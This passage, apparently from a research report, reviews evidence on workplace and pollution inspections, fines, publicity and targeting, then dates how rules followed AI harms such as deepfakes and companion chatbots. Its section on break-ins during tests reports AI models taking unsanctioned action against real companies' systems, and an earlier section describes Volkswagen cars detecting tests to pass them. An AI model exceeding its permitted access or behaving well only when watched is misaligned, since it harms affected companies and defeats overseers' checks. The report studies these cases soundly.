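### Twice as many inspections

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues also tested the more obvious remedy of sending more inspectors, in the same years and at many of the same plants. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), they worked with the Gujarat regulator to double the inspection rate at some plants, assigning the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly, and average emissions changed little.

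In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) reported that plants in the treatment group were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for breaking the standards. But the regulator was no more likely to discover extreme polluters, plants with emissions several times the limit. It reserved its costly penalties for these plants, so the average extra inspection imposed only about half the usual cost on a plant.

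The extra visits had a small effect because they went largely to plants that inspectors had ignored for good reason. When the regulator used its own discretion, it visited half the plants less than once a year and might make ten visits to those it expected to be dirtiest. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. This estimate comes from simulations with a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding about the extra visits.

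The researchers also found that Gujarat's regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. The audit experiment, which produced more honest reports, seems to confirm this. Extra visits added less to the expected penalty than honest audits did, because they raised the chance of detection mostly at plants where detection brought little more than a letter, while honest audits raised it at plants that stood to lose their electricity.

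Random inspections probably worked better in the United States because agencies there chose among dangerous workplaces rather than all employers. OSHA selected sites by lottery from those already on its list, and Cal/OSHA selected randomly from workplaces in dangerous industries.

### Beyond the reach of a trial

All of these experiments compare firms under the same law and the same inspectorate, so they can't show what would happen without either. Levine acknowledged that the Californian study doesn't measure how the threat of inspection affects other workplaces. Suppose the existence of an inspectorate cuts injuries at every plant from 20 a year to 12, and a visit cuts them to 11. A perfect trial would show an 8% reduction, while the inspectorate's full effect at the plants it visited would be 45%. But the trial would also show 8% if the inspectorate's existence had no effect and every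 plant would have had 12 injuries anyway. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to compare places or periods with and without inspectors, as in the study of steamboat explosions, and accept weaker evidence.

Catastrophes are too rare for a trial of practical size to show whether inspection prevents them. Suppose that one plant in 10,000 has a disastrous explosion each year and that inspection halves the risk. If OSHA's lottery had split its 13,251 sites evenly and followed them for four years, we would expect about 2.7 explosions among the uninspected sites and 1.3 among the inspected ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the trial would need to be nearly twenty times as large. Researchers could count minor accidents, such as cut fingers, instead, but inspections that prevent those may do nothing to prevent explosions.

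A new technology is even harder to study this way. The inspectors in these trials enforced established rules, and the researchers could count injuries or measure smoke. Neither is possible when nobody has yet written the rule or agreed on what to measure. If the harm takes decades to appear, as it did with asbestos, even five years of follow-up would miss it. There may also be too few firms. If six companies make a technology and a regulator inspects three of them at random, there are only 20 ways to choose the three. Even if all three inspected companies did better than the other three, chance alone would produce a split that complete, in one direction or the other, one time in ten.

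## Observational studies of staffing, penalties, publicity and targeting

Governments seldom let researchers randomize the size of an inspectorate or the level of a fine. To study the effects of either, researchers have to use existing differences and rule out other explanations for what followed.

### Inspectors and workplaces

The American union federation AFL-CIO counts OSHA's inspectors every year. Its 2026 report, summarised in EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High*, found 618 federal inspectors, the fewest in the agency's history, and 1,033 in the states that run their own programmes. OSHA's older count put the total at about 1,850.

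| | 1991 | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, federal and state | 1,953 | 1,651 |
| Workplaces | 6.5 million | 12 million |
| Workers | 107 million | 155 million |
| Workplaces per inspector | about 3,300 | about 7,300 |
| Years for federal OSHA to visit each workplace once | 84 | 191 |

Even the four mill inspectors of 1833 each had at most about 1,000 mills to inspect. Most of the change in workplaces per inspector since 1991 comes from growth in the number of workplaces. If OSHA and the states still had 1,953 inspectors, each would cover about 6,100 workplaces.

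The figure of 191 years applies to hardly any employer, because OSHA doesn't spread its inspections evenly. An accountant's office may never see an inspector, while a foundry with a bad record may see one every few years. Staff shortages also reduce some kinds of inspection more than others. Over the last two years in OSHA's enforcement summary, federal inspections fell from 34,625 to 30,273. Planned inspections fell by 19%, but those prompted by deaths, complaints and referrals fell by only 7%. OSHA has to deal with deaths and complaints first, so it cuts planned inspections, which are the kind the American experiments tested.

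Whether these ratios predict how many people get hurt is less clear. The ILO has used one inspector per 10,000 workers as a benchmark for industrial market economies, and the United States has one per 94,000. Yet Mehta (2026) reports that the recorded injury rate in American private industry reached a 20-year low in 2024, at 2.3 cases per 100 workers. Employers fail to report many injuries, but deaths are harder to hide, and the death rate fell slightly too, from 3.6 per 100,000 workers in 2010 to 3.3 in 2024. The number of OSHA inspectors, including the states', also fell, from about 2,200 in 2012 to 1,850 in a later count.

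This is poor evidence that inspectors are useless. Machinery improved over those years and people moved into safer jobs, so deaths might have fallen faster with more inspectors. The 2024 figures also predate the latest staff cuts. Comparing countries or states would have a different problem, because a government may hire inspectors in response to dangerous workplaces, so the places with the most inspectors could have the most accidents.

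### A century of wage inspection in Australia

Schofield-Georgeson's *When the states led wage enforcement* compiles records of cases over unpaid wages in New South Wales and the Australian federal system from 1912 to 2022. The state's Investigation Office began with one inspector in May 1911 and soon had 27, after absorbing the staff who policed factories and shop hours. This small office and the trade unions brought far more cases in the mid-twentieth century than the federal inspectorate has since it took over most of the work in 2006. The federal inspectorate started six cases in 2005–06, then aimed for 50 to 60 a year, and started 137 nationwide in 2022.

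The state inspectors managed this partly because unions did much of their work. By 1918 about half of the underpayment cases that the office took to court came from union secretaries, sometimes without any official inspection. Unions could also prosecute employers themselves and ask for a share of the penalty. A ratio of inspectors to workplaces doesn't measure the unions' contribution or how inspectors spend their time. Schofield-Georgeson cites earlier research which found that the federal inspectorate detected fewer breaches after it replaced routine visits with quick telephone checks.

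But the number of court cases doesn't show how many workers were underpaid. Many cases could mean strict enforcement or widespread cheating, and the records are patchy after 1966. Schofield-Georgeson also argues that the state office recovered more money than the modern federal one, after adjusting for wages and the size of the workforce. The adjustment doesn't work because it divides the money recovered by the average wage, then divides that by the money recovered per worker. The money cancels out, leaving only the number of workers divided by the average wage.

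The paper's own inputs allow a better comparison for two years. In 2021 dollars, the state office recovered about A$0.97 per worker in 1914, and the federal inspectorate recovered A$3.07 in 2009. As a share of average wages, the federal figure was about a sixth lower than the state figure. Two years can't establish a trend, but they don't suggest that recovery had collapsed. The federal body has since recovered more than A$1 billion in two years, mostly because a few large employers reported themselves.

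The Gujarat experiment, where doubling the inspection rate hardly changed average emissions, is better evidence on staffing than either of these national histories. But the regulator there could already visit the plants it thought dirtiest. An inspectorate with too few staff to do that would probably gain more from extra inspectors.

### Inspections with and without fines

In fiscal year 2025, the average federal OSHA penalty for a serious violation was $4,678. If OSHA chose workplaces at random and visited each one every 191 years on average, an employer with one serious violation would face an expected penalty of about $24 a year, even if inspectors never missed anything. At a site inspected every five years, the expected penalty would be about $936 a year, which is less than many repairs cost. The median penalty after a worker's death was $16,550, and prosecutors have brought only 144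 criminal cases under the Act over worker deaths since 1970.

Even so, penalties seem to matter. *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety regulatory enforcement* (Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues, 2016) covered 43 studies published between 1990 and mid-2013, selected from nearly 12,000 results in 13 databases. It found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, and moderate to limited evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect. An earlier review led by Tompa had found no clear effect on injuries from new safety regulations, but a clear effect from penalties for breaking them.

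When injuries fall after a fine, the fine may not be the cause, because inspectors issue fines where they find hazards. Suppose they visit 100 factories, find a dangerous machine in 60, and find nothing wrong at the other 40. They fine the 60 and order repairs. If the repairs prevent injuries and the fines have no effect, injuries will still fall only at the factories that were fined. To isolate the effect of the fine, researchers would need to compare factories with the same hazard but different penalties. In another systematic review, *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, Mischke, Verbeek and colleagues call for randomised trials of enforcement methods.

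The effect of an inspection with a penalty has also varied over time. Gray and Mendeloff (2005), in *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries*, applied the same statistical model to three periods. An inspection with a penalty reduced injuries that led to lost work time by about 19% in 1979–85, 11% in 1987–91 and 1% in 1992–98, and the last figure wasn't statistically significant. They found the decline in nearly every group of plants they examined but couldn't fully explain it. Inspectors may have dealt with the easiest hazards in the early years, or the remaining injuries may have had causes, such as heavy lifting, that no standard covered.

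The decline may not have been permanent. Haviland and colleagues (2012), in *A new estimate of the impact of OSHA inspections on manufacturing injury rates*, studied Pennsylvania manufacturers with 20 to 250 employees between 1998 and 2005. Inspections with penalties reduced injuries by 19% to 24% a year for two years, while inspections without penalties had no clear effect.

OSHA's lottery implied a smaller reduction from an average inspection, 9% in the later analysis by Johnson, Levine and Toffel and 4% in the planned analysis. If only half of those inspections had led to a penalty and the rest had achieved nothing, the 9% average would mean a reduction of about 18% at the penalised sites. That is close to the Pennsylvania estimates, so the two studies may agree better than they seem to. The lottery is still the safer guide, because a statistical model may not remove all the improvement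 that usually follows a bad year.

The 1977 study of American coal mines found that fines had a negligible effect, which is some evidence against them. But mine inspectors could also order miners out of a dangerous pit, which cost the owner far more than the fine. An inspection can therefore be expensive for the owner even without a large penalty.

### Fines that rise with each breach

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) treats plants that repeatedly break its air pollution rules much more harshly than first offenders. It designates the worst as "high priority violators", which face closer scrutiny and higher fines until they fix the problem. This resembles Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid.

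Escalating penalties can work with few fines. Suppose a plant exceeds its smoke limit every year unless it buys a £500 filter, and inspectors always catch it. A flat fine of £40 would cost it £400 over ten years, so it would pay the fines and keep polluting. If the first breach instead brought only a warning and each later one a £100 fine, ignoring the warning would cost £900 over the same period, so the plant would buy the filter and never pay a fine. A flat £100 fine would also persuade it to buy the filter, but would impose the same fine on a plant that broke the limit once by accident.

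In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimated the effect of the EPA's practice of treating repeat offenders more harshly. They used records of inspections, violations, fines and plants' investments in pollution control to model how a plant decides when to invest. They then simulated a regulator that collected the same total in fines but treated repeat offenders no more harshly than others. Damage from pollution was 164% higher in the simulation than under the EPA's approach.

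Nobody observed the regime without escalation, so this result depends heavily on the model. The model assumes that plant managers understand how the regulator will treat them after each breach and weigh those future costs correctly. A manager who thinks only about this year's budget would respond less to the threat of higher fines later. The direction of the result is more believable than its size, since even a fairly short-sighted manager has some reason to avoid a status that makes the next breach more expensive.

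Escalating penalties also require frequent inspection, since a firm that inspectors rarely catch may never get past the warning. The EPA expects state agencies to fully evaluate most large sources of air pollution about every two years, so its threat of higher fines next time is fairly credible. The same threat would matter very little to an ordinary American workplace, which might wait a century or more for a second visit.

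### When a neighbour pays the fine

The experiments on inspected firms couldn't detect general deterrence. In *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) looked for it among American pulp and paper mills. The mills had to report their river discharges every month, so the researchers could see violations at mills that no inspector had visited recently.

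In the year after a regulator fined a mill, the violation rate among mills in the same state fell by about two-thirds. The other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. In a state with ten mills that each had three violations a year, a two-thirds fall would prevent 20 violations. Only about two of those would be at the fined mill, so a study of that mill alone would miss about nine-tenths of the benefit.

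Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect on compliance. This is better evidence that money matters than the reviews of safety inspections provide, because sanctions with and without fines both follow a violation. However, regulators presumably save fines for more serious cases, which other mills are more likely to hear about.

The estimate also assumes that nothing else changed when a state fined a mill. The fine may have been part of a wider crackdown, with more visits and tougher letters to every mill, and the estimate would then attribute the全 effect of the crackdown to the fine. The mills also reported their own discharges, so some may have changed what they reported rather than what they discharged. Each state had few mills, all dealing with the same regulator, and a fine probably has less effect on other firms in an industry with thousands of small ones, such as building.

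### Press releases

In an article by the Institute for Work & Health, Tompa suggested that governments could strengthen general deterrence by publicly naming employers that break the law. Matthew Johnson, one of the economists who studied OSHA's lottery, tested this idea. From 2009, OSHA's regional offices generally sent a press release to local newspapers and trade publications when a penalty reached a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. According to the American Economic Association, two regions had used the cutoff since 2002.

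Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, took firms with penalties just above and just below the cutoff and compared how many violations inspectors later found at other sites nearby in the same industry. The two groups of firms should be much alike, but only those above the cutoff were likely to appear in the local paper. OSHA hadn't announced the policy to the public, as Johnson (2014) notes in an early draft, so most employers could learn of it only by seeing a press release.

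A press release led to 73% fewer violations at sites within 5 kilometres. The effect was weaker farther away, and injuries fell too. The appendix to *Regulation by Shaming* gives a more cautious estimate, which counts every penalty above the cutoff whether or not OSHA issued a release. By that estimate, neighbours had 0.43 fewer violations, 19% below the control group's average of 2.29. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 40% to a rise of about 3%. The effect seems to have lasted, with an estimated fall of 22% in the third year. Publicity very probably improved compliance, but the size of the effect is much less certain than the 73% figure alone suggests.

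Johnson calculated that one press release improved compliance as much as 210 inspections would. The comparison relies on other research, reported by the American Economic Association, which found that inspectors find 48% fewer violations when they return to a site after a typical inspection. By that measure, a press release improved compliance at each neighbouring site within 5 kilometres about one and a half times as much as inspecting that site would have. Within 50 kilometres, Johnson (2022) estimates that the effect was 75% of what inspecting each site would have achieved.

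Johnson told Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* that after a press release, OSHA makes about 311 inspections of other sites in the same industry within that radius. Three-quarters of 311 is 233, but the published figure is 210, or about 68%, so Johnson probably used a slightly different estimate of one of the effects.

The equivalence favours press releases, because it counts a release's effect on every neighbour but an inspection's effect only on the site inspected. If each inspection also prevented as many violations at neighbouring sites as at its own, one release would prevent as many violations as 105 inspections. The number is also lower in less crowded industries. With 30 nearby inspections instead of 311, the original calculation gives about 20. Press releases can't replace inspections, because OSHA has nothing to publicise until an inspector has found serious violations.

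These results are compatible with the trials of warning letters. OSHA's letters did little to reduce injuries, and Norwegian firms ignored an announcement that audits would become more frequent. Those messages were about what a regulator might do, whereas a press release or a fine at a neighbouring paper mill shows firms what the regulator has already done to a similar firm.

The effect of publicity was much larger where unions were strong. Johnson thinks employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their workers, so shame may not be the main reason that firms responded. The effect was also larger where local newspapers were healthy. An inspectorate would probably achieve much less by publishing its findings where workers had no union and nobody read the local paper. The British alkali inspectors identified works only by number in their reports, so they gave up any benefit that publicity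 might have brought.

### Choosing which sites to visit

Inspectors can also prevent more injuries by visiting different workplaces. Johnson, Levine and Toffel trained machine-learning models on the results of OSHA's lottery to predict where an inspection would prevent the most injuries. In their simulation, OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many serious injuries by making the same number of visits to those sites.

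Simpler rules would have captured much of this gain. OSHA ranked sites by their injury *rate* in a single past year, and that rate depends partly on luck. Ranking by the average *number* of injuries over several years reduces the effect of luck and favours large sites, where a successful inspection helps more people. Suppose a workshop with 50 workers has 16 serious injuries per 100 workers a year, or 8 in total, and a factory with 1,000 workers has 6 per 100, or 60 in total. An inspection that prevents 9% of a site's injuries would prevent 0.7 a year at the workshop and 5.4 at the factory.

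Under this rule, OSHA would neglect the people in the greatest danger, because a worker in the workshop is more than twice as likely to get hurt. Inspecting a large factory also takes longer, so counting visits exaggerates the gain somewhat. The simulation also assumes that employers wouldn't react. If small firms learned that OSHA had stopped visiting them, some might become careless, which could offset part of the gain. Assigning some visits at random would limit this.

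In Gujarat, too, visits that the regulator chose itself had more effect than random ones. But it chose them using its officials' knowledge of the plants rather than a formula, and that knowledge may include facts that are never recorded in a database.

Any targeting formula is limited by the quality of the reports it uses. The US Labor Department's inspector general found that between 2016 and 2020, an average of 59% of establishments failed to send OSHA the yearly injury reports they owed, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026). OSHA couldn't tell whether a particular establishment had to report, so it couldn't remind or effectively cite those that failed to. If OSHA chose sites only from the reports it received, a dangerous employer could avoid a planned visit by sending nothing. Bryant and May had kept its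 phosphorus cases off the official list in much the same way.

OSHA's records of its own inspections contain errors too. Congress limits inspections of small employers in low-risk industries, and in 2026 the inspector general warned that nearly 500 inspections over 14 months might have broken that limit. OSHA checked 27 of the files, found that four inspections met none of the exceptions, and attributed the other 23 to coding errors. A model trained on such records could reproduce their errors.

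### Pollution on unwatched days

A firm that knows when the regulator will be measuring can behave well only then. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, found evidence of this in American air quality. Many monitors for fine particles sample the air only once every six days, partly because someone has to collect and weigh the filter. The EPA publishes the sampling dates in advance and uses the results to decide whether an area meets the legal limits.

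Zou used satellite measurements to see how much dust and smoke was in the air on the other five days. The monitored areas were about 1.6% cleaner on sampling days. A six-day cycle falls equally often on every day of the week, so lighter traffic at weekends can't explain the difference. The gap was larger when pollution was high and a city risked breaking the limit. Local governments were also more likely to issue air-quality warnings on sampling days, which suggests that officials helped time the reductions.

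Even an average gap of 1.6% can decide whether a city passes. If the annual limit is 12 micrograms per cubic metre and the true average is 12.1, a monitor that samples only the cleaner days will record about 11.9. The city would then avoid the pollution controls that its true average should have triggered.

The gap can be much larger when one company controls both the source of the pollution and how it responds to the test. In 2015 the EPA announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and fully operate their pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring emissions during ordinary driving.

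Zou's result and the Volkswagen case are consistent with the finding that inspections improve compliance, because cities and carmakers both responded strongly to measurement, but they did so only while it was happening. The American trials probably suffered less from this problem because researchers counted injuries over whole years, not on the day of a visit. In Gujarat, however, the independent engineers had to arrive unannounced for their readings to be informative.

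Continuous monitors would remove the gap in air quality, and sampling on random days would reduce it without requiring more samples. But state and local agencies run most American monitors, so the officials who would have to keep the sampling dates secret often work for the governments that will be judged on the results.

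## How long rules have taken to follow AI harms

These studies all cover rules that officials were already enforcing. For many AI harms, the rule is new or doesn't exist yet. Three AI harms are documented well enough that they can be dated in the same way as phosphorus and asbestos: sexual deepfakes, companion chatbots used by minors, and AI models that broke into real companies' systems during tests.

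| Event | Sexual deepfakes, US | Sexual deepfakes, EU | Companion chatbots and minors, US states | Break-ins during tests, EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First documented harm | December 2017 | December 2017 | October 2024 | July 2026 |
| Official recognition | 2019 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| First statute | 2019 (Virginia), 2025 (federal) | 2024 (sharing), 2026 (tools) | May 2025 (New York) | 2024, in general terms |
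| Enforcer with powers | 2019 (Virginia), 2025–26 (federal) | December 2026, with gaps | November 2025 (New York) | August 2026 |
| First measured fall in harm | No reliable count | No reliable count | No reliable count | No reliable count |

The longest of these lags is about nine years, compared with 34 for asbestos and 49 for the British mills. The oldest of the AI harms is only nine years old, so a longer lag couldn't have ended yet, and any harm that will go thirty years without a rule isn't in the table. The shorter lags therefore don't show that governments have become faster.

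### Sexual deepfakes

A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to do something they didn't. In December 2017 the journalist Samantha Cole reported in the online magazine Motherboard that a Reddit user was putting famous women's faces into pornographic videos. In July 2019, 19 months later, a Virginia law took effect that made it a crime to share such images maliciously to harass someone.

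Congress took much longer. Several bills had failed before senators introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024, after teenagers at schools in New Jersey and Texas had made fake nudes of their classmates. The president signed it on 19 May 2025. Sharing the images became a federal crime at once, but platforms had a year to set up a process for removing them within 48 hours of a valid request. The federal lag was about seven and a half years for people who share the images and eight and a half for platforms. Only 11 months of that time passed between the bill's introduction and its signing.

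Some enforcement has followed. In May 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, wrote to a dozen websites urging them to comply, and in June the Justice Department seized websites that had published fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). The FTC depends on victims to find breaches, and its guide *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) is for people whose removal request a platform has ignored for 48 hours.

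The EU at first dealt with deepfakes indirectly, through privacy and transparency rules (Euronews, 2026). A 2024 directive required member states to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes, but gave them until June 2027. In late December 2025, xAI added picture editing to its chatbot Grok, and people used it to make and share huge numbers of sexualised fakes of women and girls (Seck and Maier, 2026, *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*). Lawmakers were already amending the EU AI Act, and they added a ban on AI systems that make such images or child sexual abuse material. The ban applied from 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the Grok scandal and nine years after Cole's article. This sequence fits the theory that legislatures respond to disasters.

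The ban in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) covers two kinds of system. The first is intended to make this material, and an official can often establish that intent from a website's advertising. The second makes it as a foreseeable and reproducible outcome, and its provider lacks reasonable safeguards. To prove a breach involving the second kind, an official has to test the system and then judge which safeguards would have been reasonable.

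*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten biggest "nudifier" sites were still accessible in at least two EU countries on the day the ban began. Only one, governed by Estonian law, seemed to have gone, according to *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but a site with a hidden owner outside the EU may never pay it. The expected penalty for such a site is small because a sanction is unlikely, even though anyone with a web browser can detect the breach. One day is too short to judge the ban, but the owners had known about it since July and evidently did not fear it enough to close in advance.

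Officials may have more success with the large companies that help people reach these sites. The European Commission has formally asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are preventing the spread of nudifiers. Meta had run at least 9,156 advertisements for such tools in the weeks after 10 September 2025, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025).

Some countries also lacked an enforcer. A week before the ban began, the Austrian Greens said in a press release (Grüne, 2026) that three member states, including Austria, had no basis for enforcing it. They said Austria still hadn't named an authority on 2 December, 16 months after the deadline. On a strict reading of "enforced in practice", the EU's lag for these tools hasn't ended.

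Courts can add to the delay. In July 2026 xAI sued to block a Minnesota ban on nudification technology. The technology writer Mike Masnick, who thinks society should shun such apps, argued that the law was so broad that it was clearly unconstitutional. If the court agrees, Minnesota will have to write a new one.

Use shows no sign yet of falling. Ten leading sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, and the leading sites in the newer analysis received over 38 million in October 2026. The two lists may contain different sites, so these figures don't give a reliable growth rate.

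### Companion chatbots and minors

A companion chatbot plays a friend, partner or fictional character in conversations that can last months. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after long exchanges with a character on the app Character.AI. His mother sued the company that October, creating the first public record of the harm. A later lawsuit concerned Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, whose death in November 2023 is the first known and came 11 months before that record. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle these cases in January 2026, and no court decided whether the chatbot had caused either death.

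New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, about a year after the first lawsuit. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they aren't talking to a person. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day for violations. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, adds protections for minors, including a reminder at least every three hours to take a break. New York's law took effect 24 months after the first known death, and California's took effect 26 months after it.

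SB 243 lets an injured person sue for at least $1,000 per violation but doesn't give any official the job of checking compliance, so it is debatable whether the law has an enforcer. Families usually can't see a company's records until they sue, and by then the harm has happened. The law's special duties apply only when the company knows that a user is a minor, so a company may escape them by not asking about age. British mill inspectors also had trouble establishing children's ages, although they could see the children in person.

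An existing regulator had acted faster. In February 2023, nine months before Peralta's death, Italy's data protection authority ordered the maker of Replika, another companion chatbot, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of risks to children. The authority could use general data protection law, so it didn't need a new statute, but its order applied to one company in one country.

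### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that, during a test, two of its models had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, calls it the first documented case of its kind. Anthropic disclosed four incidents involving its own models between 30 July and 9 September, and Meta and Google confirmed others. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases, across ten evaluation runs, of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

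Here a relevant rule came before the harm. Since August 2025 the EU AI Act had required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The Commission's power to enforce those duties began on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. If the duties cover such break-ins, that would be by far the shortest lag in this history. Lawmakers achieved it by writing broad duties before anyone knew exactly what would go wrong. But a duty to reduce risk is much harder to check than a limit on acid gas, and nobody will know how much the duty requires until the Commission acts on such a case.

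EU officials were also poorly informed. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face case from a company blog post, according to Gao's *EU AI regulation enters the "substantive enforcement" stage* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The duty to report might not have helped, because the Act defines a serious incident by results such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, and a company could argue that a break-in with no lasting damage does not qualify. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison that found neither the EU nor California requires companies to report near misses.

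Unlike Bryant and May, which hid its phosphorus cases, OpenAI disclosed the break-in, but officials still depended on what the company chose to publish and when. The UK institute knew about its 19 events because its own staff ran the tests.

### The EU AI Act's calendar

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed attempt so far to set a timetable for AI rules in advance. The dates below come mainly from the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), which its researchers updated in October 2026.

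| Date | What happened or is due | Original date, if changed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposed the Act | |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act entered into force | |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions applied | |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose AI models applied | |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules applied, and enforcement of the model duties began | |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on nudification applied | Added in 2026 |
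| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting CVs and scoring credit | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 |

The whole process will take more than seven years. The proposal came 19 months before ChatGPT, and the Parliament and the member states added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. Without that chapter, the Act would have contained little that applied to frontier developers when it entered into force.

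The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems by 16 months for one group and 12 for the other. One of its two main stated reasons was that technical standards were late. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the law, so without one it has to work out for itself what the law's general requirements mean. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the harmonised standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

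The second reason for postponing the rules was that many governments were late in appointing enforcers. According to Gao, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission about their contact point for market surveillance by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the Commission had wanted to tie the start of the rules to the readiness of the standards, but lawmakers chose fixed dates. With fixed dates, slow work by the standards bodies doesn't automatically delay the law. But the dates don't guarantee that the standards will be ready, and the first one appeared with only 14 months left. If the rest are late again, companies will have the same argument for another postponement.

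Critics object to the delay for opposite reasons. When the Commission proposed it in November 2025, Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, told Euronews (2025) that a biased model could deny people loans without their knowing. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the high-risk rules demand too much of companies and says the EU has only gained time, since companies will face much the same burden later.

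Norwood's objection is sound, but the delay probably removed less than 16 months of real protection. In a country without an authority, the rules due in August 2026 would have lacked an effective enforcer, as the British mill law of 1802 did. Still, the delay took away law-abiding companies' reason to start complying.

The delay also lets more systems qualify for a permanent exemption. A company that lawfully puts a type of high-risk system on the market before the rules apply can generally keep selling that type without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Under the original timetable, a CV-sorting program launched in November 2027 would have had to comply from its first day. Now the company can sell it to private employers for years without complying. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid large changes, including some that might make the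 system safer.

### How far the technology moves in a year

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the evaluator METR reports that AI "time horizons" are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The EU's duties on general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. At METR's rate, time horizons would double about 3.3 times in a year, growing roughly tenfold, and would grow about 22-fold over the 16-month postponement.

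These factors are sensitive to the doubling time. METR puts the time horizon at about an hour in March 2025 and at up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026. Taken at face value, that is a doubling every 4.2 months, or about a sevenfold rise in a year. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because METR used newer, harder tasks for the later one. Whatever the exact rate, the first models that officials can inspect will be very different from those that companies were selling when the duties began.

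A tenfold longer time horizon doesn't mean ten times as much harm. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a model that finishes half of them may still be too unreliable for many uses. The measure also doesn't account for how many people use a model, what they use it for or how good its safeguards are.

Its relevance depends on how much skilled work a harm requires. Suppose a fraud would take a skilled person ten hours. A model with a two-hour horizon would rarely manage it, but a year later a model with a twenty-hour horizon would probably succeed more often than not, so the fraud would become practical within one grace period. By contrast, an app can make a fake nude in a few moments, and people were making sexual deepfakes in 2017 with far weaker technology. The break-ins during tests are much closer to what METR measures.

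The pacing problem therefore explains some AI lags better than others. Sexual deepfakes were recognisably the same harm in 2017 and 2025, so rapid change can hardly explain most of the federal delay. It is a bigger problem for rules on frontier models, because a test or threshold that suited last year's models may miss what this year's models can do.

### Counting incidents

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. Schwab and colleagues, who take these figures from Stanford University, caution that such databases give an incomplete picture, but they think the count indicates an upward trend.

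The database relies heavily on news reports, so the count depends on what journalists notice and think worth publishing. If newspapers assigned twice as many reporters to AI, the count could rise even if harm did not. Private harms, such as those from a teenager's conversations with a chatbot, may appear only after a lawsuit, as Peralta's death did. An incident can also involve one victim or thousands.

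The count also isn't adjusted for how much people use AI. Steamboat researchers divided explosions by the miles people had travelled, but nobody has an equally good measure of exposure to AI. If the use of AI grew by more than 55% in 2025, recorded incidents per use fell. The UK institute's figure is a rate, 19 events in ten evaluation runs, but those runs were tests and may be a poor guide to ordinary use.

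A systematic search avoids some of these problems. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, whom the sites depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it. Only eight, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. For others, the researchers found a page that linked the member's name to a nudifier, or only traces in a search engine. The number of victims is eight or 50 depending on the definition, but the researchers could fix one definition and repeat the search after the ban. A fall in the number would be better evidence that the ban had worked than a drop in news stories, unless the images had moved to sites outside the 200.

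## What AI oversight bodies can do today

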